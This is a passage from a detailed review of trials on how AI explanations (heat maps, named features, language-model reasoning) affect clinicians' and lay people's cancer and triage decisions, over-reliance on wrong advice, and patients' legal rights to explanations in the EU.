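Jin and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to judge from 25 MRI scans whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind of glioma, or a lower-grade one. The surgeons' average accuracy rose from 82.5% on their own to 87.7% after they saw the model's prediction, and to 88.5% after they also saw the heat map. The second increase could easily be due to chance. The model's own accuracy was 88.0%.

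The surgeons' main fault was ignoring correct predictions, and this was the problem the heat map needed to fix. They corrected only 36 of 94 initially wrong answers when the prediction was right, but kept 42 of 50 initially right answers when it was wrong. Adding the heat map changed 13 of 759 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse.

The surgeons may have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given twice, but in interviews they also complained that the maps gave no reasons. One called a map "just confusing" because it highlighted an area that might be dead tissue but not a larger area of dead tissue.

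In the 2023 melanoma study, where the explanations named features, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without the model, then with its diagnosis, and then with its diagnosis and explanation. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% and then to 73.2%, but the last increase again wasn't significant. The explanations did increase the clinicians' confidence and their trust in the model. Trust rose more when the model's explanation overlapped with the clinician's own, so trust may have depended on how plausible the clinician found the explanation.

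The clinicians agreed with the model's wrong diagnoses 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. This rise could be due to chance, but the margin of error makes a fall of more than about one percentage point unlikely. The trial therefore provides no evidence that named features helped clinicians reject the model's mistakes.

A second melanoma study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024), had more favourable results. In it, 76 dermatologists saw 16 images with the model's diagnosis, and then the same images with explanations added. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain equal to about half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. The study had no control group that saw the images twice without explanations, so the gain might have come from the second look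 alone.

The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. With explanations, the dermatologists made 22.7 fixations per image when they disagreed with the model and 16.7 when they agreed. Without explanations, they made 19.6 and 14.2, so explanations barely changed the gap between disagreement and agreement. The dermatologists apparently either looked more closely at images when they disagreed with the model or disagreed more often on difficult images.

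*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) describes an experiment in which 28 clinicians diagnosed ten breast ultrasound images on their own, then ten more at each of four stages. The first stage added the model's diagnosis, the second the probability of each diagnosis, the third the tumour's location, and the fourth areas of high and low confidence. More explanation didn't always improve trust or accuracy. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison.

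A second paper, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), examines the confidence scores in an experiment with the same design. High scores made clinicians trust the model more, but also made them over-rely on it and lowered their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and less likely to agree with the model. High scores can lower accuracy through over-reliance only if they sometimes accompany wrong diagnoses, and this model was wrong on 19% of images overall. The response form may also have encouraged agreement, because clinicians had to enter their own diagnosis only if they disagreed.

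### Written explanations

Text explanations persuade people more than heat maps do. Kayser and colleagues showed 80 chest X-rays to 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read them but weren't radiologists. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a text explanation, and 20 with both. The four conditions came in random order, and the suggested finding was right 70% of the time in each.

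Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a heat map alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. The most misleading texts contained a lot of true information but supported a wrong suggestion. With these, participants agreed with the mistake about 10 points more often than with no explanation.

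Participants nevertheless ranked text as the best explanation and heat maps as the worst. They thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate. A hospital that chose explanations based on staff preference could therefore pick the kind that misleads staff most.

A larger trial seems to contradict this. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The cases covered many diseases, including cancer. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone:

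| Output | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no support | Followed GPT-4 when right | Followed GPT-4 when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct. Only the gain from reasoning texts was statistically significant compared with no support.

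Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from GPT-4 giving more correct answers. It was right on one more case when asked to reason step by step than when asked for a single diagnosis, which could account for up to about 5 of the 7.2 points between those two groups. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, radiologists scored 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with ranked diagnoses and 89.6% with a single diagnosis, and reasoning had no significant advantage.

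That check leaves out the cases on which the formats differed, so it could miss a real benefit. The reasoning texts still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But GPT-4 made only four mistakes in that format, so it is hard to tell how the texts affect responses to wrong advice.

Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists followed wrong answers about as often when shown step-by-step reasoning (30%) as when shown a single diagnosis (25–31%), so the reasoning seems mainly to have made them accept more right answers. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps radiologists notice errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with ranked lists.

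The ranked list did worst, perhaps because a list of five diagnoses looks complete. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues point out that ranked lists may be safer with a more accurate model. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison needs repeating with a current model.

### When an unexplained output is more persuasive

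Explanations could also make a clinician less willing to follow a model. In *AI Persuasion, Bayesian Attribution, and Career Concerns of Doctors*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical model to show how this could happen, but they haven't tested it on real doctors.

Suppose a radiologist judges a mammogram normal but the software indicates cancer. She may have overlooked something she would have considered serious, such as a small mass. Li and colleagues call this an attention difference. Or she may have seen the same signs but given them less weight, which they call a comprehension difference. In their model, she always changes her mind when the difference is one of attention, but when it is one of comprehension she does so only if her judgement of what matters is fairly poor.

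Without an explanation, she has to guess which kind of disagreement it is. Her estimate of the chance of cancer is then

chance she overlooked something × risk if she did + chance she didn't × risk if she didn't

Suppose a clinician and the software disagree about a patient. The cancer risk is 80% if the clinician overlooked something and 30% if the two only weighted the same evidence differently. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that she overlooked something, she estimates the risk at 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. She changes her diagnosis because the risk is over 50%. If an explanation had shown that the disagreement was only about weight, she would have estimated the risk at 30% and kept her diagnosis. The less attentive she believes she is, the more readily she assumes that the software used something she missed.

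The same thing can happen when she suspects cancer but the software doesn't flag it. If she could see that the software had failed to detect the mass, she would ignore its result. Without that information, she may assume that it detected the mass and ruled out cancer on good evidence. An explanation showing what the software detected would be especially useful here.

In Li and colleagues' model, hiding the reasons for the software's output can improve accuracy when doctors care about their reputation as well as the right diagnosis. With an explanation, highly skilled doctors stick to their own judgement when it differs from the software's, and less skilled ones copy them to look equally skilled. Without one, the skilled doctors follow the software, so the others can do so without embarrassment. A doctor who cares only about the right diagnosis can't do worse with the explanation, because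 she can still follow the output whenever that is the best choice.

### The "transparency paradox"

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found that explanations made advice more persuasive, not less. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 written cases and asked which of five drugs each patient needed. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided them again. The advice was right 73% of the time. Some students saw one recommendation, others saw two drugs with probabilities, and half of each group also got an explanation. The table gives the average probability that students put on the right drug after seeing the advice:

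| Advice | Right, no explanation | Right, explained | Wrong, no explanation | Wrong, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |
| All students | 87.4% | 93.7% | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Explanations added 6.3 points when the advice was right and took away 4.9 when it was wrong. Because most of the advice was right, the overall gain was 3.3 points. The students who lost most had chosen the right drug before they saw wrong advice. Of these students, 35.7% ended with the right drug without an explanation and 21.3% with one.

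This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because the two explanations provide different things. In their model, an explanation shows the doctor what the software detected, which the doctor may already know. The students already had every relevant fact, so the explanation gave them an argument, which many lacked the knowledge to judge. They had averaged only 61.7% on a test of similar questions.

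Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations do more harm when shown with probabilities. They base this on the loss explanations caused when the advice was wrong, which was 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 without. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Even with explanations, students given wrong advice put more weight on the right drug when they saw probabilities (11.6%) than when they saw a single recommendation (7.3%).

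Khanna and colleagues estimate that explaining all advice would be worth $1.82 billion a year, and that explaining it mainly to less competent doctors would be worth $2.59 billion. They assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error, and they apply results from one experiment in which students chose drugs. Multiplying the number of diagnoses by the cost per error and the 3.3-point gain gives about $182 billion, a hundred times the published figure, so the calculation must include a further assumption or a mistake. The experiment also did not test the selective policies. Its data are good evidence that explanations can strengthen the influence of wrong advice, but not of how much money a policy would save.

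### Does it help to be able to check the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the answer. For example, if software highlights a path through a maze, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. It doesn't matter whether the software found the path in a sensible way, so they consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to individual decisions.

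Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five, people given explanations clearly outperformed both the AI alone and people working alone, and in all five the explanation let them check the answer. In another three, people given explanations also did better, but they did just as well with confidence scores and no explanations. This pattern fits the theory well, although Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, and none of the five tasks involved diagnosing patients.

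Several of the medical results fit too. The neurosurgeons couldn't use a coloured patch to check a tumour's grade. In the chest X-ray trial, the text could mention a sign of disease and the heat map could show where to look for it. This may be why participants resisted wrong suggestions better with both than with text alone.

The melanoma results fit less well. A dermatologist can look at an outlined feature and decide whether it is there, yet the explanations didn't reduce agreement with wrong diagnoses, possibly because these features are hard to verify. When two clinicians explained the same image, their chosen features had an average overlap of only 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the overlap between clinicians and the model. The clinicians may have chosen different features from a longer list they would all have accepted, but a claim like "irregular radial lines" is still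 harder to check than a path through a maze. Confirming that a feature is present also doesn't settle the diagnosis.

In the maze example, a highlighted path can prove that a way through exists, but one blocked path doesn't prove that there is none. Likewise, when the software marks nothing, an explanation can't show a radiologist that the breast contains no tumour. Accepting a negative result when there is a tumour is therefore both the most dangerous kind of deference and the hardest to correct with an explanation.

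The theory remains plausible but untested in cancer diagnosis. To test it, researchers could show readers the same wrong outputs with explanations of equal length, and vary only whether they can check the explanation against the image.

### The dispute over post-hoc explanations

Most heat maps and attribution methods are post-hoc explanations, in which a separate procedure approximates how an opaque model reached its output. Hatherley and colleagues defend these explanations but first set out the case against them. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that such an explanation must be partly wrong, since a perfect one would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. She adds that a heat map explains only which parts of an image the network focuses on. Boris Babic and colleagues call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold". Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues point out that explaining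 how a model reached an output doesn't show that the output is true.

Critics also have evidence that explanations can do harm. In studies that Hatherley and colleagues cite, people trusted a system about as much with an empty explanation as with a real one, and explanations sometimes increased automation bias. Rudin proposes using models simple enough to understand directly instead. Ghassemi and colleagues would put more effort into thorough testing.

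Hatherley and colleagues reply that doctors' own explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement, yet people rely on those explanations anyway. They add that a scientific model can be literally false and still help people understand something. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed, and a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the AI came with heat maps. Those radiologists were more likely to follow right predictions and overrule wrong ones, which is what explanations should help them do. Finally, they argue that explanations can help clinicians justify their decisions when combined with information about how developers built and tested the model.

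The comparison with doctors is the weakest part of this defence. A colleague who is unsure often hesitates or hedges, and other doctors can question her and remember how often she has been right. Khanna and colleagues argue that language models don't show uncertainty in this way, because their explanations sound equally fluent whether the answer is right or wrong. Kayser and colleagues found that explanations of wrong suggestions contained much less correct information, so a careful expert might detect some errors from the content. But participants made poor use of this difference when the explanation was text alone.

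The study of lung lesions shows that an unfaithful explanation could still improve decisions, but the trials in brain tumours and melanoma show that this doesn't happen reliably. Faithfulness matters more to people who check the model itself. An engineer checking whether a melanoma model relies on skin-marker ink needs an explanation that reflects what the model does, whereas a dermatologist deciding about one mole mainly needs an explanation she can check. A hospital may therefore need one kind of explanation for auditing its software and another for the clinic.

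### Matching the explanation to the output

The choice should begin with what the clinician can check. No trial has compared all the options below, but they are reasonable ones to try first:

| Output | What the clinician can check | Explanation to try |
|---|---|---|
| A mark on an image | Whether the marked spot looks suspicious | A named feature with its outline |
| A risk score from a list of inputs | Whether the inputs are right | The input values, with how much each one added |
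| A diagnosis from a language model | Whether the stated findings are in the image or record | Short reasoning that points to each finding |
| A five-year risk from a mammogram | Almost nothing | A calibrated probability and the model's record in similar patients |
| No mark | Nothing specific | None; the clinician needs to search the image herself |

The choice of explanation also depends on the clinician. A family doctor can correct a wrong smoking history but can't judge whether an outlined patch of breast tissue is distorted. Even clinicians with the same job may respond differently to explanations. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) tested ten sonographers estimating fetal age from ultrasound images. A model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, and adding explanations reduced it to 14.3, but some sonographers did worse with explanations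 than without. In the first melanoma study, 52 clinicians improved with explanations and 34 got worse. Some of this variation is chance, so a hospital would need to test the same clinician repeatedly before deciding that explanations don't suit them.

Letting clinicians open explanations on demand would accommodate these differences. About two-thirds of the neurosurgeons wanted an explanation in fewer than 30% of cases, mostly when they disagreed with the model. But a clinician who opens explanations only when she disagrees with the model will not see one when they agree, even if it might have revealed that both were wrong.

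Explanations also take time to read. In the chest X-ray trial, participants spent 36 seconds on a case without an explanation and 43 seconds with both text and a heat map. An extra seven seconds per case would add about 12 minutes to the day of a radiologist who sees 100 patients. That time is well spent if the explanations help her catch more errors, but not if they only make her more confident.

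Before buying a tool, a hospital can test the tool's explanations on its own past cases. The hospital should include actual mistakes by the software, both false marks and missed cancers, and randomly assign clinicians to see the output with or without the explanation. A good explanation makes clinicians reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. If it makes them accept more right and more wrong outputs, the hospital has to compare the extra cancers found with the extra ones missed, and may do better to show the output without an explanation.

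## Giving patients chatbot advice, with and without explanations

A patient who reads only "go to hospital today" from a chatbot can't tell which symptom prompted the advice, which disease it concerns or how likely it is to be wrong. She can do little more than check that she typed her symptoms correctly, ask herself whether the advice fits how ill she feels, and look for a second source.

If she follows the instruction, a doctor will at least examine her, and a mistake may only waste a day of her time. The advice "No need for a scan" is more dangerous because a patient who follows it does nothing, so a mistake may go unnoticed until a tumour causes more symptoms.

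Chatbots are sometimes wrong when they tell patients to seek care or to wait. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's tool for health questions. The tool recommended slower care than necessary in 51.6% of emergency scenarios. In non-urgent scenarios, it was right only 35.2% of the time and often suggested care that the patient didn't need.

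### Trust, intention and action

Suppose a chatbot tells a man with a cough that he doesn't need a scan. Researchers could measure whether he trusts the advice, whether he says he would follow it, whether he skips the scan, and whether skipping it was the right decision. He might doubt the chatbot but still skip the scan because the clinic is far away, or he might trust it completely and be right to. Researchers therefore need to know how good the advice was before they can treat trust or compliance as evidence of over-alignment.

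Most studies of patients use invented cases and measure trust or intention. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, instead asked 297 online workers what they had actually done. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information, about 48% said they had followed the advice and 19% said they had cross-checked it. Both figures were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. These people seem to have been fairly cautious about acting on a chatbot's advice, but few checked it. The survey relied on respondents' memories and couldn't establish whether the advice was right.

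The care patients actually seek is harder to study. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of what patients intended to do after using an AI symptom checker and what care they then sought. The tool reduced their uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. This is better evidence of benefit than a trust rating, but use of care can improve on average even when some patients follow wrong advice.

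### Trusting the answer and distrusting the label

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, measured trust and intention in experiments at MIT. They took 150 questions that patients had put to doctors on a website and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate. In one experiment, 96 people rated a random selection of answers without knowing who had written them, imagining that they had asked the questions themselves:

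| Answer | Judged valid | Trust (1–5) | Would follow it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI's, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI's, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Participants in the MIT study trusted accurate AI answers significantly more than doctors' answers, but they trusted low-accuracy AI answers about as much as the doctors'. Their willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly from that for doctors' answers with either kind of AI answer. These data don't support the claim in Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) that people preferred the AI's answers even when they were wrong.

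An answer could also be labelled "low accuracy" without being wrong, for example if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand, so they may simply have preferred clearer writing. More worrying, they rated the AI's doubtful answers almost as highly as its good ones.

In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues told 100 people that all the answers came from a doctor, from an AI or from a doctor assisted by an AI. The labels mostly made little difference, but people trusted the accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them.

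A larger experiment by Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, found clearer signs of distrust. In it, 1,502 American adults saw conversations in which an invented person asked for health advice. Participants were told that the advice came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data or ChatGPT. In two scenarios, about diet and chest pain, they rated the advice 3.53 out of 5 for credibility when it was attributed to the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. They were also slightly more inclined to think the person should take the human nurse's advice (3.36 out of 4, compared with 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT).

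Whether the advice matched people's expectations mattered about as much as who gave it. Some participants saw advice that was accurate but surprising, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux when the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Surprising advice was rated 0.48 points less credible in the chest-pain scenario and 0.20 points less credible in the diet scenario. People may therefore resist correct reassurance about a frightening symptom, whoever gives it, although one scenario of each kind is weak evidence.

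People who distrusted doctors tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. They thought they understood their health better than most doctors, or preferred home remedies. The correlation was weak (0.18), but these people may also be the least likely to check a chatbot's answer with a doctor.

Landrum and colleagues measured opinions about what someone else should do. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists had a lower opinion of AI advice but didn't rely on it less. The same may be true of patients.

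### Accuracy, tone and disclaimers

Participants were better at spotting bad advice in *But it sounded confident*, a survey by Denecke and Gabarron (2026). The 115 participants, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, saw 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. On average, about 75% of them believed each of the ten accurate answers and 23% believed each of the five inaccurate ones.

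The type of mistake probably explains much of the difference from the MIT results, because mistakes that sound reasonable are harder to spot. One inaccurate answer told the user to ignore heartburn because it is never dangerous, and only 11% of participants thought that was accurate. Another attributed a headache with disturbed vision to "probably just eye strain or dehydration", and 36% believed it. The researchers judged the accuracy of the answers themselves, without having a clinician check them.

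Tentative wording hardly affected how confident the chatbot sounded to participants. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the confidence of accurate answers at 5.4 on average when the wording was confident and 5.3 when it was tentative. For inaccurate answers, the averages were 4.0 and 4.1. Participants may have rated answers as more confident when they already agreed with them. If so, adding "probably" to an answer won't help them judge how uncertain it is.

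The survey can't show whether disclaimers work. Among answers with a disclaimer, the share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% for good advice about a rash to 89% for the bad advice about heartburn. The advice itself could explain that gap. To measure a disclaimer's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see the same answer with or without it.

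### Choosing care with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether 1,298 people in the UK made correct decisions about medical scenarios. They asked participants what the illness might be and what kind of care it needed. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked.

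According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, the models working alone named at least one relevant illness in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. But people who used the models did no better than the control group. Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement.

Over-reliance can't easily explain the result for naming illnesses. If participants had received and copied the answers that the models gave when tested alone, they would have been right almost every time. Some may have left out details that the model needed, while others may have ignored or misread a good answer. Over-reliance could more easily explain errors in choosing care, because someone who copied the models perfectly would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

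These models are now old, and newer ones may choose care more accurately or ask better questions. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a Huazhong University of Science and Technology trial that finished in July 2025, compared a chatbot with ordinary web searches among 6,360 people. Its results would help show whether the British finding holds elsewhere.

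### Explanations written for patients

If patients can't check a bare instruction, a short reason might help. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, tested three kinds on 750 people in the UK. Each person watched a video of a symptom checker that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much rarer disease of the arteries in the head. The diagnosis came with one of these explanations or with none:

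| Explanation | Content for temporal arteritis | What a patient could check |
|---|---|---|
| Main symptoms | Severe pain at the temples, with a painful scalp and jaw | Whether she has those symptoms |
| Other patients | 8,217 people with the same symptoms had this diagnosis | Nothing |
| What would change the answer | Without scalp and jaw pain, it would have suggested migraine | Whether her scalp and jaw hurt |

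The figure of 8,217 is not very informative, though it sounds impressive. The researchers made it up and used it for both diseases. A patient would also need to know how many people with her symptoms had turned out to have something else.

The type of explanation made no significant difference to trust for either disease. The results hinted at an effect for temporal arteritis, which fewer people know about, but this could easily be chance. Woodcock and colleagues treated greater trust as a sign of a better explanation, because symptom checkers can relieve health services only if people follow their advice. That makes sense when the diagnosis is right, but they didn't test a wrong one, so an explanation that raised trust in both right and wrong diagnoses would have looked like a success.

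In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) studied explanations of cancer risks calculated by QCancer, an algorithm that British researchers developed to estimate risk from symptoms and medical history. QCancer estimated a 31.9% risk of stomach or gullet cancer for one invented patient, a 65-year-old woman who smoked and had indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing.

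Some explanations were charts of SHAP values, which divide the risk among the patient's features. Others used a simpler method that changes one feature at a time and records how far the risk falls. For example, without the difficulty swallowing, this patient's risk would have been 30.8 points lower, at about 1%. The researchers presented results from the simpler method as either a chart or a list of sentences.

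The 94 members of the public rated their understanding of the sentences at 6.6 out of 10, compared with 5.6 for the SHAP chart and 5.5 for the simpler chart. They also trusted the sentences more than the SHAP chart (5.4 compared with 4.8). But when asked to pick the correct description of what the percentages meant from four options, they did no better than guessing with either method. A group of 69 medical students did reliably better than guessing only with the simpler method. So the sentences made people feel that they understood more, but there was no evidence that they did.

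Even the simpler method is easy to misread, because patients may assume that the figures are shares of a total. The five increases listed for the smoker add up to about 111 percentage points, although her whole risk is 31.9%. The features reinforce one another, so removing any one of them takes away much of the risk. A patient can still use the list to check that the algorithm has her age, smoking and symptoms right. Rago and colleagues didn't ask participants what they would do about the risk, so the study can't show whether the sentences would lead to better decisions.

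### Lay people judging melanoma

The best evidence on how explanations affect lay decisions about cancer comes from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Nature Medicine published the final version in August 2026. They asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without AI, which was right about ten of them.

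The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. The first gave only the AI's answer and its confidence. The others added a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. AI raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the effect depended heavily on whether its answer was right:

| Display | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
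|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. The overall result was still positive because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. On these figures, written explanations would give higher average accuracy than the answer alone if the AI were right more than about 58% of the time.

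About two-thirds of the 21-point loss also occurred with the answer alone, so most of the harm didn't come from the explanation. After adjustment, written explanations added a loss of 4.8 points, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about 9. There is reasonable evidence that fluent text makes lay people more likely to follow a mistake, but how much more likely is uncertain.

In one example, the AI wrongly identified a harmless but unusual mole as melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that its two halves didn't match. Mismatched halves are a recognised warning sign, but harmless moles can have them too. A person could see the mismatch in the image without knowing how little it proved. Another weakness was that the similar images always came from the category the AI had chosen, so a wrong answer of "harmless" came with pictures of harmless moles and no melanomas for comparison.

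Written explanations also made participants' confidence match their accuracy less well when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, even poor explanations persuaded them. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

Someone who always copied the AI would have been right on about 83% of the images, more than participants managed in any group, so these results don't show that lay people gave it too much weight on average. Their problem was following the AI on images it got wrong, and the explanations didn't help them identify those images. The assessment could change if a missed melanoma counts for much more than a false alarm, because most of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Assuming half the images were melanomas, as in the pool the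 researchers drew from, accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point.

### Did physicians resist the AI's mistakes?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students a harder task: naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin images, with no list to choose from. Most of the images showed eczema, Lyme disease, pityriasis rosea (a rash) or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer). The AI was right about 79% of the time.

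Accounts of the physicians' results differ. The 2025 abstract says that physicians benefited whether or not the AI was right. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that their accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while Zewe writes that they did best with a prediction and no explanation.

The paper's figures support the Columbia version. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI raised this by about 21 points. When the AI was wrong, no display changed their accuracy significantly. They gained about 26 points with the bare prediction and 18 with written explanations, but that difference could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that physicians do better without explanations.

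It also doesn't establish that they resisted the AI's mistakes, although both Xu and colleagues and Columbia DBMI interpret it that way. The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so the AI's mistakes couldn't lower their accuracy much. Copying the AI's wrong diagnosis wouldn't change the accuracy of a physician who would have been wrong anyway. To measure resistance, the researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, including when their own first answer was also wrong.

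The lay participants had a much easier task, with two options and about 70% accuracy unaided, so their accuracy had more room to fall. The medical students are a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. A larger share of them than of the physicians were "deferential", which the researchers defined as being right only when the AI was right. But someone who can't diagnose the difficult cases alone will also fit this definition, even if she ignores the AI. The finding that deferential people did worse before seeing the AI may also follow partly from the definition.

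Written explanations may also have helped the physicians judge how accurate they were. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit remained when the AI was wrong. This could matter even if a physician's first diagnosis is no better, because she is more likely to refer the patient to a dermatologist if she knows that she is unsure.

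### Seeing the AI's answer first

Some participants judged each image before seeing the AI's answer, while others saw the answer first and then reconsidered after the researchers hid it. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy among lay people or physicians.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that showing the AI first makes people more deferential. Among lay people, the share they classed as deferential was about 8 percentage points higher on average when the AI came first, but the increase wasn't significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of display and order, so 19 points is about four people.

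The finding fits what researchers know about anchoring, but this experiment adds only weak support. Asking patients for their own view first is still sensible, since it takes little effort and gives them something to compare with the chatbot's answer. But a lay person's first guess about a mole may be poor, so asking patients to describe what has changed, and when, would probably be more useful than asking them to guess the diagnosis.

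### What patients can legally demand

European patients have some legal grounds for asking why an AI reached its result. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, gives the example of a woman whose lung scan shows a nodule that software rates 87% likely to be malignant. Her radiologist has the percentage and a heat map, but neither shows why the software reached that figure.

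Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". People affected by such decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind them. But a clinician usually makes the final decision in medicine, so the article may not apply. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, because the human oversight that should protect patients can weaken their claim to an explanation.

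The patient loses most when the clinician's involvement is only a formality. Suppose a family doctor doesn't consider the case herself and refuses a referral because a risk tool gave a low score. The patient gets no independent judgement, but the doctor's signature makes it look as if a person made the decision. Any explanation the doctor gives may only repeat the software's conclusion.

A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may offer a way around this. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving the score draws strongly on it. A patient might argue that the same applies to a cancer score, but she would need evidence of how much her doctor relied on it, which hospital records rarely contain.

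The EU AI Act's right to an explanation can apply even when a decision isn't fully automated. As Ankolekar describes it, organisations that use high-risk AI must clearly and meaningfully explain decisions that the AI helped to shape to the people affected. But the right, set out in Article 86, covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Those include emergency patient triage, but cancer-detection software usually counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act, because it is a medical device. A patient with a suspicious scan may therefore have a weaker claim to an explanation than a summary of the law suggests.

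She may also have to wait, because an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Neither law is well suited to someone who consults a chatbot at home, because she makes the decision herself.

Neither law defines what would make an explanation meaningful in a clinic, even where a patient has a right to one. Ankolekar suggests that an explanation should cover what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its main limitations and the alternatives. Hospitals could then judge the explanation by asking patients questions about those points afterwards. That is a better test than checking whether the patient received a document, but a patient could answer every question correctly and still follow wrong advice.

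### Rewriting "No need for a scan"

A useful explanation should give the patient things she can check for herself. Here is one for a person with a cough, with invented figures:

> You don't need a chest scan now. You told us you have had a dry cough for ten days, have never smoked and haven't coughed up blood. If you had coughed up blood, we would have advised you to see a doctor urgently. Of every 1,000 people who give these answers, about 2 have lung cancer. The estimate uses only your answers, and nobody has examined you. Please correct any answer that is wrong. If you still have the cough on 3 March, book an appointment. Don't wait until then if you cough up blood, lose weight or become breathless.

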